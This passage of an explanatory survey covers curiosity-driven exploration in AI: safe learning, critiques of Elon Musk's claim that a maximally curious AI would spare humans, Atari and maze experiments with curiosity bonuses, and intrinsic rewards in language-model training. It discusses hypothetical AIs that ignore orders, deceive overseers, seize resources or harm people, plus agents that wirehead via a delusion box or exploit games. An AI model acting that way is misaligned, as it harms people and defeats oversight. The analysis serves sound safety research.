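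Caution makes learning slower. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) reports experiments with several safety thresholds and with none, in which the agent accumulated information more slowly as the threshold became stricter. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) presents SageDynX, an algorithm that saves effort by reducing uncertainty only in the regions that matter for performing the task well, instead of seeking complete knowledge.

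A budget on expected cost can also allow accidents, and Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular dangerous states to future work. Their guarantee covers separate runs, with the agent reset after each one. They leave open how to extend the method to an agent that has to learn in a single run without resets.

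## Whether a maximally curious AI would spare humans

Safety budgets, mentors and fading bonuses all protect people by limiting an agent's curiosity. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, has argued instead that the safest AI would be as curious as possible, because it would then want to keep humans around.

### Musk's argument

Musk gave an early version of this argument in April 2023, in a television interview about his plans for a rival to ChatGPT. He said in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* that an AI that cares about understanding the universe is "unlikely to annihilate humans because ...". When he presented xAI that July, he said humanity was probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined. He said that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, "humanity is much more interesting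 than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

He set out the argument most fully in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison on the Dwarkesh Podcast. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and he argued that only a mind that exists and is curious can do that. An AI with this mission would therefore want intelligence to last longer, grow and take more varied forms. It would also want to see how humanity develops, which it could do only if humanity continued. Killing everyone would give the AI only a very small number of extra robots, much like the ones it already had.

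This last step makes the argument stronger than the slogan, because people only have to be more interesting than whatever the AI could build with their share of matter and energy, not the most interesting thing in the universe. That share might be tiny. The Earth catches about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing.

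Musk told Patel that these are "only probabilities". His conclusion depends on at least four assumptions:

1. Training can produce an AI whose final goal is to understand the universe, in the sense Musk intends.
2. People would still be worth studying after the AI had studied them for a long time.
3. The AI would study people by leaving them alive and free, and their lives would be good.
4. Nothing else the AI could do with the same resources would interest it more.

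Even if each of the four assumptions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%.

### Curiosity as a means and as an end

The online essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that an AI can investigate the world effectively without valuing knowledge for its own sake. It distinguishes curiosity as something people value in itself, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave them, and curiosity as a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and working on it until it makes sense. An effective AI needs the behaviours, but it won't necessarily have the drive or value knowledge as an end. According to the essay, people confuse these three things when they expect any capable AI to be curious without special training because learning requires investigation. The essay makes the same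 point about survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee has to avoid trucks, but it can work this out from its errand, without fearing death.

A lawyer settling an old claim over the burned mill would ask for the same ledger in the county library as the historian. She wouldn't have to care about mills, and she would stop reading once she found the date.

An agent that uses information only as a means to another goal can calculate when to stop gathering it. Suppose the agent with the drawer of coins earns 1 for correctly naming the kind of coin it drew and loses 0.03 for each toss. Its best plan is to toss until one side is ahead by two, which takes 3.2 tosses on average and leaves it 90% sure. One more toss would still give it 0.07 bits of information on average, but that isn't worth losing another 0.03. An agent rewarded only for information, with no penalty for tosses, would keep tossing as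 long as it had any doubt.

One commenter on the essay goes further and doubts that machines need even the behaviours in a form people would recognise. Animals have to explore because each one starts out ignorant and its knowledge is lost when it dies. Robots can share everything they learn with every copy and study huge amounts of recorded human experience. Each copy could act on one fixed theory about the world, without any curiosity, while the fleet learned from which copies succeeded. Another commenter expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default. A superintelligence could plan its own inquiries, but a curiosity reward is an effective way to improve the weaker system it develops from.

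The second commenter may well be right about training, since random exploration works badly when rewards are sparse. But neither outcome supports Musk's argument. If an AI gathers information only as a means, it has no reason to study people unless its task requires it. If it keeps a curiosity drive from training, it will be curious about whatever the training bonus measured.

### Whether training would produce the right curiosity

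Three days after Musk presented xAI, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that nobody could make a maximally curious AI on purpose, because reinforcement learning rewards behaviour and many different goals lead to the same behaviour during training. An AI rewarded for everything that looks curious might uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune, but what it valued might be knowing the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system, because it would then know everything in it. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they would complicate matters. Or it might value complexity in the technical sense and replace people with random noise.

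How serious these examples are depends on the formula used to reward curiosity. Rewarding surprise favours static over people, but rewarding information gain doesn't, and it also gives an agent no reward merely for making the world simpler.

Musk's own description in 2023 was less safe. According to a machine transcript on Readwise, he wanted the AI to aspire to the truth and "minimize the error between what you think is true and what is actually true". As a training score, this is close to the goal of the prediction-seeking agent, which did best by shutting out everything it might get wrong. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the later version: if an AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to be sure of is "nowhere".

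Musk could reply that he meant learning about the world as it is, without tampering with it. That is reasonable, but the trainers would still have to turn it into a score, and none of the usual curiosity formulas treats people differently from anything else.

Alexander concedes that every AI company has trouble instilling a particular goal, but he thinks curiosity makes it harder. An AI that follows orders is useful today, so companies can practise on many weak models before they build a dangerous one, while it is unclear how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. Small errors also look worse with curiosity, since an AI with a slightly wrong kind of it might want to dissect people alive. Finally, orders can be changed. If Musk told an obedient AI to be maximally curious and it started dissecting people, he could tell it to stop, but an AI with curiosity as its own goal would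 have no reason to listen.

The best answer to this last point is that AIs may not stay obedient. Musk told Patel it would be foolish to assume that people could control machines with a million times their combined intelligence. If he is right, the machines' goals will matter more than anyone's orders. But Alexander's advice is about the years before then, when orders still work and people can correct their mistakes. That control may fail is a reason to choose the machines' goal carefully, but it doesn't show that the goal should be curiosity.

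Patel also objected that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, so an AI could be excellent at finding the truth about physics and still have terrible aims. Musk replied that people who can't escape a system will do their physics within it, and that these physicists had to be truth-seeking for their machines to work. His reply seems to grant Patel's point, because accurate beliefs about rockets didn't stop people from building weapons for the Nazis.

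Musk also said that "reality is the best verifier", since a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel answered that an AI could get the physics right and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk proposed better tools for looking inside an AI, which would let engineers trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin. Such tools would be valuable, but the check on the AI's honesty would then come from the tools rather than from its curiosity.

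### Teaching an AI to lie

Musk has a separate, stronger argument for truthfulness. Gizmodo Australia reported that in April 2023 he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie" by making its models politically correct. His favourite illustration is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from learning what it is. On Musk's reading, HAL concludes that it must deliver them dead. He repeated the example to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026. In Huxiu's Chinese version of that interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he says that forcing a model to accept two contradictory statements as true would drive it to something like a split mind.

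A film can't show what a real system would do, and this one can be read another way. Mowshowitz sees HAL as a machine that does what people asked for instead of what they wanted, which is also Alexander's worry about curiosity. Contradictory premises are bad for reasoning, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from them, but language models learn from huge numbers of texts that contradict one another, and a model can learn to say something false without believing it.

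A better reason to take Musk's warning seriously is that if a company trains an AI to mislead people on one subject, the AI may start to mislead them on others, including its own plans. Its makers would then find it much harder to tell whether training had given it the goal they intended. This danger is the same whatever the goal is, so it is a reason to train AIs to be honest. Curiosity alone won't make them honest, since a curious agent might lie to a librarian to get into a locked archive.

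### How long people would stay interesting

Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. A curious AI might likewise find human flourishing interesting for a while, then move on to something else. Even at the start, it might not need living people. Alexander predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and study crude simulations instead. Later it would lose interest in the simulations and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

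Musk's argument has some merit because human history isn't finished, and a scan of everyone alive today wouldn't contain the inventions and quarrels of the next century. A simulation accurate enough to predict them might take more resources than observing real people, and the AI would still need real people to check it against. The theory of ideal agents also gives Musk some support. An AI rewarded for information gain would avoid wiping out humanity while it still had much to learn from living people, because it couldn't undo the loss, just as the patient agent left the unmarked hatch until last.

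This protection is only temporary, because the AI would eventually run out of things to learn from people. The details of their lives would still be unpredictable, but they would teach the AI nothing new, like further tosses of a coin whose odds it already knows. An agent that seeks surprise would keep getting reward from people, but it would get more from television static, which also takes fewer resources to produce.

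So Musk needs a measure of interest that always counts new human history as interesting and never counts static. People have roughly this sense of what is interesting, which is why they watch the news rather than static. But it comes from what they care about, including one another. Giving an AI the same sense might be about as hard as giving it human values, and Musk proposed curiosity partly to avoid doing that.

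An AI that finds different things interesting than humans do could keep people alive without preserving what matters to them. Alexander imagines one that finds the formation of fingerprints the most complex thing about humans and their food culture the dullest. Such an AI might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge.

### Interesting lives and good lives

Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness. Or it might want to study both, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group.

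Experimenters find out what causes what by treating similar subjects differently, as when they compare a treated group with a control group. An AI that wanted to know how people respond to hardship would therefore have a reason to cause some. If it ran a town's water supply, it could learn a good deal by turning off the water. A human engineer might be just as curious about the result, but she would leave the water on because she also cares about the town. An AI whose only final goal was knowledge would leave it on only if it expected to learn more that way.

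Patel offered chimpanzees as a comparison, saying that humans are trying to understand the universe but haven't spent much effort on expanding the chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. By October he was using the comparison himself. According to Huxiu's summary of the Isaacson interview, he said a superintelligence would treat humans as humans treat chimpanzees in a reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them.

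Chimpanzee reserves show that a powerful and curious species can let a weaker one live, though the stronger species decides how big the reserves are. They are poor evidence that curiosity is the reason. People protect chimpanzees partly out of sympathy, and for decades people also kept chimpanzees in medical laboratories out of curiosity.

Survival could be the worse outcome if the AI took an active interest in people. Mowshowitz asks whether people would have a good time if an AI redesigned humanity to be as interesting as possible to the AI. Musk told Patel that he expects Grok, xAI's chatbot, to care about expanding human civilisation, and that he will make a point of telling it to. If that instruction worked, Grok would have a concern for people in addition to its curiosity, and that concern would keep them safe. Grok's behaviour is evidence about xAI's training more than about the argument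 that a curious AI would spare humans.

### Other uses for the same atoms

Patel accepted that humans are more interesting than rocks, but objected that an AI could turn the same matter into something more interesting than either. Musk replied that more copies of the same robot would add very little, and that the AI would want variety as well as numbers. Mowshowitz answers that the AI could make the robots different from one another. He also thinks Musk keeps comparing humans with weak alternatives. An agent that maximises something compares each option with the best alternative, and Mars is far from the best that a superintelligence could make of a planet. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* likewise says in a footnote that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

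Musk's best reply is still that the AI would give up little by sparing people. It could fill other star systems with a million kinds of robot and leave humans on Earth, a possibility that Patel himself raised. If nothing like humanity exists anywhere else, keeping even a fairly dull humanity might be worth giving up the use of one planet.

But sparing humans is a small sacrifice only for an AI that has already left Earth. A new superintelligence would start here, where it would need the same electricity, land and factories as everyone else. Musk expected electricity to run short even before then. He told Patel that by the end of 2026 companies would have more AI chips than they could power, which is why he wants to put computers in space. He talked of launching 200 gigawatts of computing a year, and eventually 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year from the Moon. The Moon launches would add 1,000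 to 2,000 times the average power use of the United States, which is about 500 gigawatts, every year. If this worked, it would ease the competition on Earth. It also suggests how much power a project to understand the universe might use.

Such a project has no natural stopping point, because each gain in knowledge tends to take more resources than the last. Each further decimal place in an estimate, for example, takes about a hundred times as many observations, and finer questions can also require larger instruments and more computing power. For an agent that wants information as a means to other goals, the next decimal place eventually isn't worth the resources it takes, as with the seventh or eighth toss of the coin. An agent that values only knowledge never reaches this point. Even if it has a finite amount left to learn, that amount can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

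Suppose a calculation would teach the agent a thousandth of a bit but needs all of a city's electricity. The agent's score counts only what it learns, so it would take the electricity unless it could learn more from the city with the power on. It would do this without any hostility towards the city, and even if its curiosity weren't especially strong.

Most ambitious goals give an AI some reason to acquire resources and survive, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Mowshowitz complains that Musk never explains why curiosity would be an exception. Musk's argument relies on this tendency, since it starts from the claim that an AI can't understand the universe unless it exists, and should therefore want more intelligence in it. Designers could set a limit, such as a fixed energy budget for the AI's inquiries, but its curiosity would then no longer be maximal, and people would be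 relying on the budget for their safety.

### What else could protect people

Musk presents curiosity as the best idea he has. When he launched xAI, NBC San Diego reported, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. He also preferred curiosity to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Alexander sympathises, but replies that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone, and couldn't take that choice back.

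Musk also worries that programmed morality might flip into its opposite. People call this the Waluigi problem, after the Nintendo character who is heroic Luigi's opposite. In 2023, Alexander saw little evidence for it. He added that, if the effect were real, curiosity could flip just as easily, and the resulting AI might sterilise the Earth because it preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

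Rob Bensinger, whose response Mowshowitz reproduces, still defends the pause that Musk dismissed. He argues that humanity's survival need not depend on AI finding people worth bringing along, because they can still press for an international ban on developing superintelligence. Musk has also suggested a more modest safeguard. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'*, he told Isaacson that competing companies should get access to each new model a week before its release to look for dangers. This check would not depend on the model finding people interesting, but a week is a short time to test a superintelligence that might be hiding something.

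In December 2026 Musk told *Tablet* magazine that he also wanted to instil freedom of action and freedom of thought in AI, as Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports. In a second Huxiu article, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), which covers the same conversation, he suggests that an AI's goal could be to maximise humanity's total freedom of action. This is rather like empowerment, calculated for people instead of for the agent. It would answer much of the criticism, because people in tanks or control groups have very little freedom, however interesting they are. But Musk described these as American values that much of the world doesn't share, so someone would again have to decide whose morality to use.

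## Experiments with agents in games and simulated worlds

Nobody has built the AI that Musk describes. Existing curious agents mostly play old video games or move through simulated mazes, where researchers can restart them after any mistake. Most experiments report the game's score, others count the rooms or squares the agent visited, and a few compare the agent's predictions with the rules of its world. Only the last of these measures whether the agent came to know its world, because an agent can get a high score by repeating one route, or walk through every room without learning what anything in them does.

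### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores, was for several years the standard test of a curiosity reward. DQN, a neural network from 2015 that learned many Atari games from the screen alone, explored only by taking occasional random actions. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it still scored zero after 200 million frames of the game.

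In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues added their pseudo-count bonus to a later version of DQN. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had found 15 of the 24 rooms in the game's first level, while the same agent without it had found 2. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 then and 3,439 after 100 million frames, when one run was consistently scoring 6,600.

Two years later, random network distillation raised the average score to 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. Without the bonus, the agent averaged 2,497. Burda and colleagues trained most of their agents on 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames a second. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run visited all 24 and completed the level once.

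The agent hardly ever finished the level because the last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once, and opening a door earns points immediately. To reach the last room, the agent has to leave two of the easier doors shut and save two keys for the last two. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for reaching new places was too small to make up for the points the agent lost by waiting.

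Once the agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with the most dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations are hard to get into, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and continue to earn a bonus. In a game, the agent can lose at most a life this way, but a robot with the same bonus would need something like the safety budgets described earlier.

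Later work has surpassed these scores. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) avoided the exploration problem by starting the agent at chosen points in one recorded successful game. *First return, then explore* (2020) presents Go-Explore, a program that returns to a place it has already reached and explores from there. Go-Explore substantially outscored the human world record of 1.2 million points, after the researchers patched a bug that made the score roll over. One version learned to lose lives on purpose, because dying was a quick way back to the entrance of a room.

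### Results on other games

Success in *Montezuma's Revenge* was a poor predictor of success in other games. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on five more Atari games with rare rewards. The table gives the average scores at the end of training. The prediction-error agent differs from the random network distillation agent only in what its second network predicts.

| Game | No bonus | Prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
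|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation made a large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. In *Pitfall!*, no agent scored any points.

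Bellemare and colleagues had tried their bonus on a broader set of 60 games, using a different learning algorithm. The agent failed to score at least 50% better than random play in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. The median score rose only slightly, which makes sense if random exploration is good enough for most of the games.

Each new bonus tended to come with a better learning algorithm or a longer training run, so it was hard to tell how much of the progress came from curiosity. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) therefore tested every bonus with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained each agent for 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, then tested it on other games with the same settings.

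The bonuses still helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents with one consistently reached 2,500 points and often more, while epsilon-greedy exploration did poorly. The oldest bonus, the pseudo-count, did at least as well as the newer ones and reached about 5,000. But on five of the six hard games, the bonuses did no better than epsilon-greedy, which was clearly ahead on *Gravitar*. On the games where exploration is easy, random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module only matched epsilon-greedy, and pseudo-counts made the agent worse on every game except *Seaquest*.

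The comparison was somewhat unfair to random network distillation. Ali Taïga and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as many frames as Burda and colleagues, and they left out other parts of the original method that had mattered greatly to its score. Tuning on a single game may also have given the bonuses the wrong weight for other games, but a designer facing a new task wouldn't know the right weight either. The result also fits the progress of agents without any bonus, whose scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* rose from zero to about 2,500 points between 2015 and 2018 because their learning algorithms improved.

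### Playing without a score

The effects of a curiosity reward are easier to see when an agent has no other reward. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* using only the reward from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and it learned to cross more than 30% of the first level. It also learned to dodge and kill enemies, though it got no reward for either, possibly because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable. The agent never got past a pit 38% of the way through the level. Jumping the pit takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and the agent died there each time, so it got no sign that there was anything beyond it.

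Burda and colleagues repeated this on a much larger scale in 2018, with 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They removed the game score and the signal that a run has ended, because that signal can reveal the task. For example, in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will score well.

The agents with inverse-model features, like those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. (A figure caption in the paper gives 71% and 67% for most of the training.) Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the score. On *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent learning from 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

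*Breakout* shows why this can work. As the agent knocks out bricks, the pattern of those remaining becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so hitting more bricks earns the agent both curiosity reward and points. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Burda and colleagues think that designers deliberately make games in which a player who looks for something new also makes progress. If so, the results reflect the design of games as much as the value of curiosity, and there is less reason to expect them in environments that nobody designed for a player.

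Even in games, curiosity does not always lead to higher scores. In a few, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents seemed to explore in ways that had little to do with scoring, and some did worse than random play. In *Pong*, a simple table-tennis game, the rallies kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was keeping the ball in play instead of trying to win. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the program running the game.

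In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained with random network distillation and without the game's score found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. Four of the five runs under the best settings reached 6,700 points at some stage. The agents picked up keys because keys open doors to new rooms, and their scores later fell because nothing rewarded them for repeating what had become familiar.

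An agent might do well in one level simply by memorising it. Pathak and colleagues checked this by moving their *Super Mario Bros.* agent from Level 1 to levels it had never seen, still without any score. They measured how far it got on average:

| Agent | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Trained on Level 1, then on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| Trained on the new level only, for as long as the second stage above | 400 | 12 |

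Level 3 looks similar to Level 1, and the agent's skills transferred immediately. Level 2 has a night-time background, and the agent needed more training there, but it then did better than an agent trained from scratch. So it had learned something more general than a single route.

With more training on Level 3, however, the agent got much worse. Pathak and colleagues explain that it reached a point it couldn't get past and could already predict everything before that point, so its curiosity reward fell almost to zero and its policy slowly degenerated. The agent had no other task to maintain its skills once that reward was gone.

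### The television in the maze

Mazes make it easier to separate exploring from skill at a game. In a 2017 paper, Pathak and colleagues used a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where an agent had at most 2,100 steps to find a vest and earn a single reward of 1. When the agent started 270 steps away by a good route, it never learned to reach the vest without curiosity, but it learned to reach it every time with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which rewards the agent for prediction errors. From a starting point 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three training runs. Agents given random extra rewards instead never reached the vest, even from the closer starting point, so an extra reward alone was not enough.

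The paper also compares the agent with VIME, which approximates information gain. From the closer starting point, VIME averaged 46% and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module averaged 100%. This is weak evidence against information gain as a reward, because VIME's result came from another group's experiments with a different learning algorithm. The score also measures only whether the agent found the vest, not what it had learned about the maze.

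Pathak and colleagues then replaced 40% of the agent's view with static. Their agent still got a perfect score, but an agent that predicted every pixel did much worse. The first agent's features could leave out the static because the agent's actions had no effect on it.

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the noisy-TV problem in their game experiments, so in 2018 they built an environment to produce it, in which the agent controlled the noise. They started with another nine-room maze, where the agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or stay still. It began in the room farthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent with only this reward never found the goal, whereas agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

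Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which switched the television to a random channel. This drastically slowed the curious agents, whether they used inverse-model or random features, though some eventually reached the goal consistently. The test shows that a television can be a serious distraction, but the published curves average only three runs, too few to show reliably how often an agent would overcome it.

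The problem then appeared, unplanned, in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the random network distillation experiments, the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of taking the new one, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The prediction-error agent in the table above, which averaged 400 points, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway, it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across, and the two rooms look very different, so its prediction error stayed high. The agent with random network distillation only had to recognise each room, so the doorway stopped being interesting to it.

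*Beyond Surprise* describes a later television test, from 2023, in a different simulated maze. An agent with no curiosity reward scored 0.85. The only curious agent that did better scored 0.9, using random network distillation together with a memory that reduced the reward for watching the television. The agent without curiosity could evidently find its way around this maze, so a curiosity reward had little to add, while the television could still lower the curious agents' scores.

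### Knowledge-seeking agents in a grid world

These results don't measure how accurate the agents' beliefs were. Random network distillation doesn't require an agent to predict what its actions will do, so the agent can find 22 rooms without a model of any of them. The ideal agents described earlier do have explicit beliefs. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built small versions that run in a web browser. These versions work with a limited set of hypotheses and plan a few steps ahead by sampling possible futures.

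The experiments take place in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square contains a dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time. In an experiment with a source of noise, the agents that sought high-entropy observations became "hooked on noise" and did not explore, while the agent that sought information gain explored normally. Theory had predicted this difference, and it persisted despite the approximations needed to run the agents on a computer.

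Aslanides measured how much of the maze the agents explored. By step 200, the information-gain agent had long since visited every square it could reach, but it still had a little to learn because dispensers sometimes give nothing. A square that had given nothing so far might still contain a dispenser.

How much an agent explores also depends on the hypotheses it starts with. Aslanides gave a reward-seeking agent two different sets of hypotheses about a maze with one reward dispenser. With the first set, the agent knew there was exactly one dispenser, so it stopped exploring after finding it. With the second, the agent assumed that any square might have a dispenser, regardless of the others, so it kept looking after finding the only one and earned less on average. Neither version of the agent valued knowledge for its own sake, but the second explored more because it started out knowing less.

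Another test gave a reward-seeking agent something like the delusion box. One square in the maze changed the agent so that everything it observed afterwards had the highest possible reward. The agent, which could plan six steps ahead, searched for the dispenser as usual until this square came within that range, then went straight to it. After that, it no longer tried to do anything useful, because every action seemed equally good. This is what Ring and Orseau had argued a reward-seeking agent would do.

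In a random version of the maze, the reward-seeking agent unexpectedly collected significantly less reward than two entropy-seeking agents that weren't trying to collect any. Aslanides had no good hypothesis for why. The approximate planning may be partly responsible. If so, that is a reason for caution when applying theorems about ideal agents to programs that approximate them.

### Six rewards compared on what the agent learned

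The recent experiments described earlier don't show how accurate the agents' models were either. Wendl and colleagues (2026) reported results on their race car's task reward and safety budget, and Hou and colleagues (2025) on how much ground their simulated car covered.

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, did score the model. They generated many small worlds, most of them with 100 places connected by corridors and rooms, and let agents with six different intrinsic rewards explore them for 2,000 steps. The agents began with no knowledge of how the places were connected. For each action, they estimated the probability of ending up in each place:

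estimate = (times the action led there + 1/100) / (times the agent took the action + 1)

The accuracy score is the root-mean-square difference between these estimates and the true probabilities. Suppose an action always leads to the same place. The estimate for that place is 1% before the agent tries the action, 50.5% after one try, and 90.1% after nine. The error after n tries is 1/(n + 1) of the initial error, so the first try removes half of the initial error and the tenth removes less than 1% of it. An agent therefore improves its model fastest by trying actions it has never taken.

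Gruaz and colleagues also recorded how many places the agent had not yet found and how evenly it spread its visits. Spreading visits evenly is useful in a world that can change, because an agent that often returns to each place will notice when its beliefs about that place have become false.

On average across 135 types of world, information gain was the best reward for finding places and for learning an accurate model. Novelty, a form of count bonus, was the best reward for spreading visits evenly.

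Agents that sought surprise were almost as accurate as those that sought information gain, probably because these worlds contain little noise compared with the television tests. In some of them, one room moves the agent to a random neighbouring place. With four equally likely neighbours, each move brings 2 bits of surprise once the agent knows the room. An action it has never tried brings about 6.6 bits, because the agent gives the result a probability of only 1%. The agent therefore prefers untried actions to noise as long as any are within reach. Gruaz and colleagues found that the surprise-seeking agents did tend to stay in the random room, but only after they had learned enough about the rest of the world. This made their visits uneven. A screen of static would bring far more than 6.6 bits and could trap such an agent from the beginning.

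Empowerment did badly on everything. The agent had to work out its influence from its own estimates, and in a place it didn't know, every action seemed equally likely to lead anywhere. Unknown places thus looked like places where it had no control, and it preferred to stay where it had already been. (The version in the study is a simplified one. Earlier work on empowerment assumed that the agent already knew how its actions worked.)

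The ranking of the other rewards depended a good deal on the shape of the world:

- In worlds with one room that is easy to fall into, novelty found new places fastest. The agents that sought surprise or information gain wanted to try every action, and many of the actions led back to that room.
- In worlds with one room that has many exits, surprise and information gain produced better models, because the agent has to return to the room many times to learn where all the exits lead. Novelty kept the agent away from a room it had already seen.
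- When the places lay in a single line, novelty was one of the best rewards for finding places and for accuracy. When the paths branched like a tree, it became one of the worst, because the agent tended to miss parallel branches.

An experiment in one kind of maze can therefore make almost any of these rewards look better than it is, which may also explain some of the disagreement among the Atari results.

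Gruaz and colleagues then tried a reward that was half information gain and half novelty. Agents with this reward came close to the best score on all three measures in every type of world, and they also did very well when they had to collect an ordinary reward. So the agents that learned the most about their world gave up little else. However, these worlds were small enough for an agent to keep an exact count of what each action had done. An agent that sees through a camera can't do this and has to estimate both its information gain and its novelty with methods like those in the Atari experiments.

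## Experiments in training language models with intrinsic rewards

A language model working on a mathematics problem may write hundreds of words before it gets any score, much as an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* may act for a long time before it gets a reward. Some researchers have tried to help by adding the kinds of exploration bonus that led agents to keys and new rooms in the game. Others reward a model for being confident and also call this reward intrinsic, although its effect is nearly the opposite of encouraging exploration.

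### Training with verifiable rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program draws the next token according to these probabilities. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. The reward usually comes only at the end. It is called a verifiable reward if an automatic check supplies it, for example by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests on code.

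A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, works in three steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable, by an amount that depends on each answer's advantage.

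advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the question is how a price changes if a shop raises it by 20% and then lowers the new price by 20%. Of eight sampled answers, five are "unchanged", two are "4% lower", which is right, and one is "4% higher". The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

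### Why the range of answers narrows

This procedure can only reinforce what the model happens to write. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Guided-RLVR* that the chance of a group containing a given approach is at most the size of the group times the approach's probability. If the model solves the price problem with a diagram once in a thousand answers, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will include a diagram. Training makes the correct approaches that do appear more likely, and since probabilities must add up to one, the diagram tends to become even rarer, although it is a valid approach. Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse.

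The narrowing shows up when researchers compare a model's accuracy on a single answer with its pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Spider, a set of queries they had not used in training. GRPO raised the accuracy of the model's most probable answer from 69.0% to 74.7% but lowered its pass@16 from 94.6% to 82.9%.

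In the same paper's mathematics tests, however, GRPO raised pass@k on five of six benchmarks, so the training there did more than make the model more likely to give answers it could already find.

### A bonus for the model's own surprise

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count bonus. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, sorted these lists into cells and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

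Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, uses the model's own probabilities instead:

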